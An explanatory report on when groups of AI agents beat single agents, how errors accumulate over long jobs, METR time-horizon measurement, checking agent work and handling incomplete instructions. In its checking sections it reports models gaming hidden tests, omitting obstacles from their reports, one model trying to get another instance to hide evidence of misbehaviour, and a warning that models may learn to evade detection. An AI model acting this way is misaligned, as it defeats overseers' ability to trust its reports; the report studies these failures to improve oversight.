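Even then, the agents have to share the right facts and use them properly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent gets only part of the evidence. After debating, the agents did worse than a control group that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. The test used only one openly available model, but it shows that agents with different evidence can fail to combine it.

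### Equal compute on short questions

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of agent group, giving each the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question required several facts, and the models were Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debating agents 38.0%. They found that with 500 tokens or more, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

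The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were less clear. With a budget of 500 tokens, its debating agents scored 66.0% on one test and its single agent scored 60.0%. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting didn't reliably control the amount of thinking, and that a group's separate calls produced more visible reasoning than one call with the same nominal budget. Some of the debating agents' lead may therefore come from extra computation.

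The researchers also tested the exception for degraded context by heavily corrupting the text. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured groups then beat the single agent, because dividing the work helped them pick out what mattered. The experiments covered only reasoning about text, not tool use.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested agents that act. They compared a single agent with a group of three (a planner, an executor and a critic), all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They automatically improved both systems' prompts, using an equal number of model calls for each. In the household chores of ALFWorld, the group succeeded in 76.9% of tasks and the single agent in 75.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 134. In the WebShop shopping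 test, the group scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245. Chance could explain both gaps.

The group and the single agent made equal numbers of calls only while the researchers were improving the prompts. In the ALFWorld test, the group made 32 calls per task and the single agent made 18, so the group did not outperform the single agent even with more computation. The automatic search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. This fits the information argument, since a critic that runs on the same model and receives the same observations as the executor has little to add.

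In most published comparisons, the single agent gets only one attempt. A fairer rival is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. To find out how many answers a debate is worth, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages after the first round, the debate costs as much as

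k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. Comparing this debate with a single answer gives it a twentyfold advantage.

In one of the audit's studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the answers those agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the group less accurate.

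*PACE* uses a small model to suggest how that can happen. Suppose that in each round of discussion, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it and 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. If half the agents are right at the start, corrections raise the share of right answers by 10 percentage points and abandoned answers lower it by 5. If 80% are right, the share rises by 4 points and falls by 8. The gains and losses balance when 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, of the agents are right. This could also explain why discussion helps weak agents more than strong ones, although the break-even point depends entirely on the rates at which agents correct wrong answers and abandon right ones.

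Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies found that groups of agents scored 4.2 points lower on average than single-agent methods that took several samples or had a matched budget. Groups scored lower on average in eight of the studies and higher in one. Of 123 group results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated sampling. The audit includes the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

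Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They tested Llama 3.1, an older 70-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and estimated how long each method would occupy the hardware. One of the methods was mixture-of-agents, in which models answer in parallel and further models combine the answers, layer by layer.

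| Method | Best score within about 20 times the computation of one answer |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

All the agents saw the same question, so the gain must have come from better use of computation rather than new information. This is possible because a model that reads several attempts can combine their good parts instead of only picking one answer, as a vote does. But with 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over self-consistency could be due to chance. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on MMLU-Pro, which used a different model and equal numbers of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency. The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger, at least for older models answering exam questions.

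### Jobs that take hours

Companies that build large groups of agents want them for much longer jobs than these. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that as tasks get longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. A company might gladly pay for five times the computation to get the result in a fifth of the time, but an equal-compute comparison doesn't count the time saved.

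Using several agents saves time on some jobs, such as the wide searches on which Kimi Team tested its trained orchestrator, but not on all. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 programs from each program's documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. Groups wrote better programs than single agents but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. In the slower set-ups, the lead agent stopped and waited whenever it gave a worker a task. Leads that kept working were faster, but with little guidance they sometimes finished before their workers had reported back.

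Extra agents were most useful for planning. When the workers only explored the original program and the lead wrote the code, the results were as good as when workers helped throughout, at half the cost. Each worker could examine a different part of the program and report facts the lead didn't have. Even cheap models did this well, but when they wrote code, the result was worse than a strong agent's solo work. On a test that supplied the program's structure, there was less to discover, and help with writing the code was more valuable.

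Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, provide the best evidence that groups of agents do better than single agents when both use the same total compute. They gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or formalising a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Using 100 agents running a 27-billion-parameter model, they compared 100 agents working alone with ten groups of ten, whose members could post notes on a shared forum. The groups won on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best group averaged 54.8 points out of 100, while the best single agent averaged 19.0.

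Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best of N attempts:

expected best score = μ + σ × a

μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation, and a depends on N. If scores follow a bell curve, a is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Groups of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten groups should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The groups get fewer attempts, but their higher average more than makes up for it. The actual advantage was somewhat larger than the formula predicted.

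One group of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from luck in this way. Wang and colleagues tested this on four jobs, and ten groups of ten did better on all four, by 8% to 30%. Making one agent the manager of a group of ten lowered scores. An orchestrator helped on the finance benchmark, perhaps because those questions had obvious parts to assign to different agents.

Adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. On the machine-learning task, doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by 0.7 points. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent working for 6 hours. This is consistent with the information argument, because the agents start with the same instructions but try different things, and after a few hours each has results that the others lack.

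### Work beyond one context window

Builders of large groups also point out that some jobs don't fit into one agent's context window. In one experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents improved routes on two floors of a building. Each group member saw only its own floor, while the single agent saw both. The group reached the targets for both floors in 19 runs, compared with 9 for the single agent and 16 for the best of six independent agents. The gap was smaller on a smaller version of the task, where the group reached its target in 39 of 40 runs at 23 cents a run, and the single agent in 32 at 16 cents.

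Dividing a large job can help each agent focus on its part, as Tran and Kiela's exception suggests. But a single Kimi K2.5 agent got much of the same benefit by clearing old material from its context window.

### Models trained to cooperate

Most of the controlled studies tested models with no special training in teamwork. Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Dylan and colleagues all used prompts to assign roles to existing models. OpenAI's training with other agents could reduce the coordination overhead that these studies measured, so their results may understate how well today's best models work together.

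Some evidence suggests that groups can do more than save time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which groups outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the group finished. Groups helped most in long jobs where agents could check their progress, and the jobs that Wang and colleagues chose were also of this kind. But we can't tell how much training contributed to OpenAI's success with 10,000 agents, because OpenAI hasn't published an equal-compute comparison with one agent or with an untrained group.

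Setting Priya up has few of the features that favour a group of agents. The job is short, many steps must wait for others, one agent can read most of the relevant systems, and no program scores the result. Her employer should probably start with one agent and add another only where permissions require it. A university setting up 200 new employees could instead give each of them a separate agent, because the set-ups hardly depend on one another. Anthropic similarly uses simple groups to look for security flaws, pointing each agent at a different piece of software.

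## How errors accumulate over a long job and how they are caught

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make about 20 mistakes over the 2,000 steps of setting up 200 new employees, and roughly 19 of the 200 will arrive to find something wrong.

### The arithmetic of many steps

The simplest model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that one uncorrected mistake spoils the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability

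P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a job of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, and a job of 100 steps only 37%. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a step. If each of Priya's ten steps takes six actions and the 99% applies to each action, the chance of a faultless set-up is 55%.

Turning the formula around gives the length of job that an agent completes with probability s:

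n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why progress in AI can look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step test score, but it lets an agent complete jobs with ten times as many steps at the same 50% success rate.

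A checker has a similar effect. If it catches and repairs 80% of mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%.

It also helps to check early. Suppose a perfect check comes only at the end of a 100-step job, and the agent starts again whenever it finds a mistake. At 99% per step, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If the check comes after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty ten, it needs about 111. (This works only if the agent can undo or safely repeat those steps.)

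Real mistakes aren't spread so evenly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would fail on only 1.6% of tasks. Trying again therefore helps less than the simple model predicts, because an agent that failed once has often met a task it can't do. For example, the university's agent might set up 190 people correctly but get all ten people with unusual names wrong.

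### How METR measures time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

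success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the 80% horizon by reading off the task length at which the curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, as a new hire would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. An HR officer who knows the payroll program might add Priya in five minutes where a newcomer needs an hour, and METR would count this as a one-hour task.

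Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file, as of October 2026, for models released between November 2025 and April 2026. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, and the last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.19 |
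| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. An employer who can't check every result should care more about the 80% horizon.

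### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, who also estimated the diminishing returns from adding agents, proposed a version of the simple model that uses time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like radioactivity, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

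success rate = 2^(−t/T)

The success rate is 80% when t/T is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for any model.

All six ratios in the table are lower than that. For Opus 4.6, the half-life predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes. The intervals are wide enough that most of the individual mismatches could be chance, but all six are in the same direction. The six results aren't fully independent, though, because the models attempted the same tasks.

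Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate rise or fall during a task by adding a parameter, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

This is the half-life model if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 and were below 1 with statistical significance for every model. At 0.6, the predicted ratio is 0.32^(1/0.6), or 0.15, which is close to the table's average of 0.17.

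The failure rate could appear to fall just because some tasks suit an agent better than others. If an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its overall success rate is 80% for tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% for tasks of about 3 hours. The ratio of those two lengths is 0.22, although the failure rate is constant within each kind of task. GPT-5's split between tasks it always completes and tasks it never completes fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as agents making most of their mistakes while working out what a task requires.

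METR's choice of curve may also contribute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Fitting a single curve to both ranges might make success on tasks of several hours appear to fall more gradually than it does, which would lower the ratio. The result also means that a model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

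The choice of curve matters most when a task requires high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. With k at 0.6, it is 37 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he considers horizons at this level deeply uncertain. Payroll needs at least 99% reliability, so 50% horizons are a poor guide to whether an agent can run it unchecked.

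### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which date from January 2026. To place an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has very few. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR announced the task set, it counted 31 tasks of at least 8 hours but had timed people on only 5 of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

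This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 60.6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that nobody could therefore tell whether its high score reflected a real acceleration or a statistical accident. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores those attempts. The estimate is 11.3 hours (5–40) if they count as failures, 71 hours (13–11,400) if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours is so far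 the highest figure in METR's data file, but it is already outside the range that METR trusts, and today's best models are newer. The title of METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

The trend is more robust than any single estimate. With the January tasks, METR found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. METR averages the times from successful human attempts only, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

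Other evidence suggests that the horizons overstate the length of task that agents can handle in everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies and finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools.) Part of the gap arises because task length is measured in human working time, and the companies' experts know their own systems and work faster than METR's newcomers. But METR also chooses tasks that are self-contained and easy to score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. The task "Get Priya ready to start on Monday" is short by METR's standards but fairly messy.

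### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simple model also assumes that an agent is as reliable on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

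Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the result.

Models also do worse as the context window fills up. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pre-training. A model that has learned to continue text with whatever is most likely to come next will tend to follow a run of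 wrong answers with another wrong answer.

Larger models weren't any less prone to it, but models that reason before answering were. Qwen3's thinking versions were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context window also helped models that don't reason, which may partly explain why a single Kimi K2.5 agent improved so much by clearing old material. Telling a model to verify its own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

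Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% reliability per step and Gemini's to 99.8%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The counts can't be applied to office work because these models are from 2025 and adding numbers has only one right answer at each step. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic settings, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

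In Hamilton's analysis, however, k is well below 1, and it should be above 1 if mistakes made further mistakes more likely in most long tasks. The two findings are compatible, because METR's results combine many different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard ones could hide a failure rate that rises within each task. The recent models METR tested also reason before they act, which stopped mistakes from leading to more mistakes in Qwen3. The risk for Priya's employer is probably greatest with a cheap model that doesn't reason, on a job where one agent enters hundreds of people in a single session. Starting a fresh session for each employee would avoid most of that risk.

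### Checking the work

A test takes fewer resources than any other kind of check. It is a program that compares a result with a rule, for example that Priya's start date is a working day or that her monthly pay is a twelfth of her salary. It applies the rule the same way however often it runs, but it covers only what its author thought of, and an agent can satisfy it without doing the job, such as by typing a full stop where the test requires a surname.

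GPT-5.6 Sol did this in more sophisticated ways. In one of METR's tasks, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Other models do this too. Metavert cites an earlier METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before it settles the scores. An employer can make tests harder to game by preventing the agent from accessing them or the files they rely on.

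Many mistakes in office work leave a trace in the system, so the harness can compare what the agent reports with what the system contains. After the agent says that it has added Priya to the payroll, a script reads her payroll record and compares the salary, bank details and start date with their sources. This check would reveal that "Save" had only stored a draft. The check works best when the source is independent of the agent. If the agent typed the wrong salary into the HR record and then copied it to payroll, the two records would match, and only a comparison with Priya's signed contract would reveal the error. The script should also read the records again at step 10, in case somebody has changed one.

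A script that compares fields can't tell whether the welcome message is friendly or whether a laptop suits Priya's job, so the employer could use a second model as a critic for these questions. Critics are flexible and fairly cheap to run, but they raise false alarms. Suppose a critic catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps. In 100 steps with one mistake, it will raise about five false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones. The agent then has to avoid changing work that was already right.

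### Why a similar critic misses the same mistakes

The 80% in these calculations has to be the share of the agent's own mistakes that the critic catches, which can be much lower than the share of mistakes it catches in general. Two copies of a model have the same training, so if the first has learned to treat a surname as required on every payroll form, the second has too, and it will approve a surname that the first invented.

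Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps. Six in ten of these mistakes are slips, such as a misread digit, and the other four come from false beliefs that the critic shares. The critic catches 95% of the slips and none of the rest, which leaves an error rate of 0.43% per step. Over 100 steps, the critic raises the chance of success from 37% to 65%. More critics of the same kind could catch the remaining slips, but they couldn't raise the chance of success above 67%, because they would all miss the errors that come from shared beliefs. If a different sort of checker also caught half of those errors, the chance of success would be 82%.

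Voting has the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from several attempts barely increased the number of steps a model could manage. In the experiment by Dylan and colleagues, a critic running on the same model as the executor never changed a decision. A model from another company is a better choice, though it may have picked up the same error from the same websites. A critic with different evidence, such as the pass system's manual or the contract, is better still because it can catch a mistake without being more knowledgeable than the agent.

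A critic can also fail because the agent influences it. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6 Sol included the model trying to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The harness should therefore give the critic the original instruction and the system's records, as well as the agent's account of what it did.

People are slower and more expensive than any of these checks, but they have information the models were never given. An HR officer, for example, may remember that Priya asked to use only one name. People are most useful for approving steps that are hard to reverse and for reviewing cases where the other checks disagree. They need to see the evidence for each step, because they can't tell from a confident summary alone whether the agent did the work correctly.

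### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

All these checks are easier if the agent admits what went wrong, but newer models aren't always more likely to do so. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

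One possible cause is the way developers reward models. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A report that doesn't mention a missing file can look more complete, and AI judges may overrate it. This explanation is a guess, and two tests can't show how often users would run into the problem.

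An omission of this kind does more damage in a workflow than in a conversation. If the laptop agent can't open the price list and returns only "Laptop request handled", the orchestrator marks step 5 as finished and releases the welcome message, which tells Priya to collect her laptop on Monday. A critic that checks for false statements would miss the error, because no agent has made one.

The harness can expose unreported failures by requiring an entry for every step. Each entry has to contain either evidence, such as an order number that a script can look up in the supplier's system, or the words "not done" and a reason. A missing entry stops the job. When comparing agents, the employer should score "not done" above a wrong answer, because scoring them equally favours agents that guess. A model that reports fewer problems than its predecessor isn't necessarily having fewer. METR gives a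 similar warning about misbehaviour in general: a future model that is caught less often might only have learned to evade detection.

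## What a short instruction leaves out

An agent could carry out every step correctly, report every obstacle and still get Priya's first day wrong, because "Get Priya ready to start on Monday" leaves out most of what it needs to know. Her manager hasn't said which laptop to buy, who has to approve the purchase, which files Priya may open or what counts as ready. "Ready" might mean only that she can log in, or it might also include having a desk and someone to meet her.

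In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of office, programming and tool-use tasks by removing four kinds of information: goals, constraints, inputs and context. The manager's sentence leaves out all four kinds: what "ready" means (the goal), the laptop budget (a constraint), which Priya is meant if the HR system contains two (an input), and the fact that new employees spend their first morning at the Leeds office (context).

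### Where the missing facts are

What the agent should do about a missing fact depends on where it could find it.

| Source | Examples for Priya's first day |
|---|---|
| Records | The laptop that others in her job received, the access rights for her role, who approves purchases |
| Common practice | A login should work before the first morning, and a welcome message should give a time and a place |
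| A particular person | Priya wants to use only one name, and her manager is about to move her to a confidential project |

Transfer helps mainly with common practice. A model that has read thousands of welcome messages doesn't need anyone to explain what goes in one. With records, transfer helps the agent work out where to look and how to read an access list, but the agent still has to open the list. It can't learn the manager's plans for Priya from training on other companies' documents.

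In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that the project turned out to need. The researchers estimated that the project itself contained enough information for the agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, and that the rest had to come from the user.

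Agents often miss even the facts they could find. Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 64 programming and research tasks in which the agent can discover every requirement by reading the project's files or running its code. For example, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out might ask for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most payments that timed out had already gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

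Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when the instruction listed all five requirements. When it covered at most two, they completed 3% to 28% on the first attempt. A model fails the whole task if it misses one requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements with the shorter instruction, down from 89% with the full one.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed 100 failed attempts. In 25 of them, the agent's main error was to replace a rule documented in the project with its own and keep defending it. Knowing common practice may encourage this mistake, just as a familiar-looking program can discourage an agent from checking the manual.

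Other facts are missing from the records. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists five reasons: nobody wrote the rule down, an accident has just happened, new information has arrived, a system has changed, or somebody made an error in the record. In Priya's case, the pass printer might have broken this morning, or the HR system might still list an approver who left last week. An outdated record is a particular problem because the agent finds an answer and has no reason to ask.

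### Asking or guessing

An agent that asked about everything would be little use, since answering forty questions could take the manager longer than doing the job. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result is worth more than the user's time and effort. If the answer would settle the matter, this means asking when

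(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose each question takes up £5 of the manager's time:

| Decision | Chance the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the welcome message with "Hi" or "Dear" | 70% | £1 | £0.30 | Guess |
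| Which laptop to order | 90% | £200 | £20 | Ask |
| Whether Priya may see salaries | 98% | £10,000 | £200 | Ask |

A rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get all three wrong, and no other threshold would work for all of them. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

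But the method depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If the agent is 99% sure about the laptop but is right only 90% of the time, it expects to lose just £2 by guessing, so it doesn't ask.

The agent can also search the records before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out when the agent should stop searching. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so the chance of success falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third, and eventually it is better to ask than to search again.

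Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent gets on with that work. In one of their examples, the chance that a person ends up answering is 50%, and adding a single unit of work raises it to 75%. The agent might therefore ask about the laptop at once and create Priya's account while it waits, since the account doesn't depend on the choice of laptop.

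### Whether agents ask when they should

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 shortened reports of software problems, with a simulated user who had the full versions and could answer questions. The models generally asked no questions unless their prompt required them to. When it did, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports.

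Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI, designed a harder test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), adds three to five pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information to each of 300 database and programming tasks that leading models could usually do without them. One task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who gives the missing fact if the question is about it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

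The agent can't resolve these obstacles by guessing, and it often can't see them until it starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues also penalise agents that ask too many questions, by combining the share of obstacles resolved with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four out of five obstacles by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%.

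The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts in the spring of 2026.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

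GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 did so more often, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, apparently as shares of the 300 tasks. It listed Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, but that model's results in the paper average about 24%, so the test has probably changed too. The best score is still about twice Opus 4.6's score on the leaderboard.

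The agents on this leaderboard have a prompt saying that a knowledgeable person is available. Commercial products don't always encourage questions, and some discourage them once the agent has started work. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of tasks with its standard settings and 53% once the researchers added instructions about asking questions and another tool for asking them. Similar changes raised Claude Code's rate only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. Employers therefore can't assume that a model with a good HiL-Bench score will ask questions in the product they buy.

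Models can also learn when to ask questions, and this skill transfers between fields. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. Training on database tasks improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although each field had only 30 test tasks.

### The right question at the right time

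An agent that knows something is missing still has to find out enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, then builds the software without further contact. For two models, Li and colleagues also tried giving the agent no contact with the client, or complete requirements from the start:

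| Model | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

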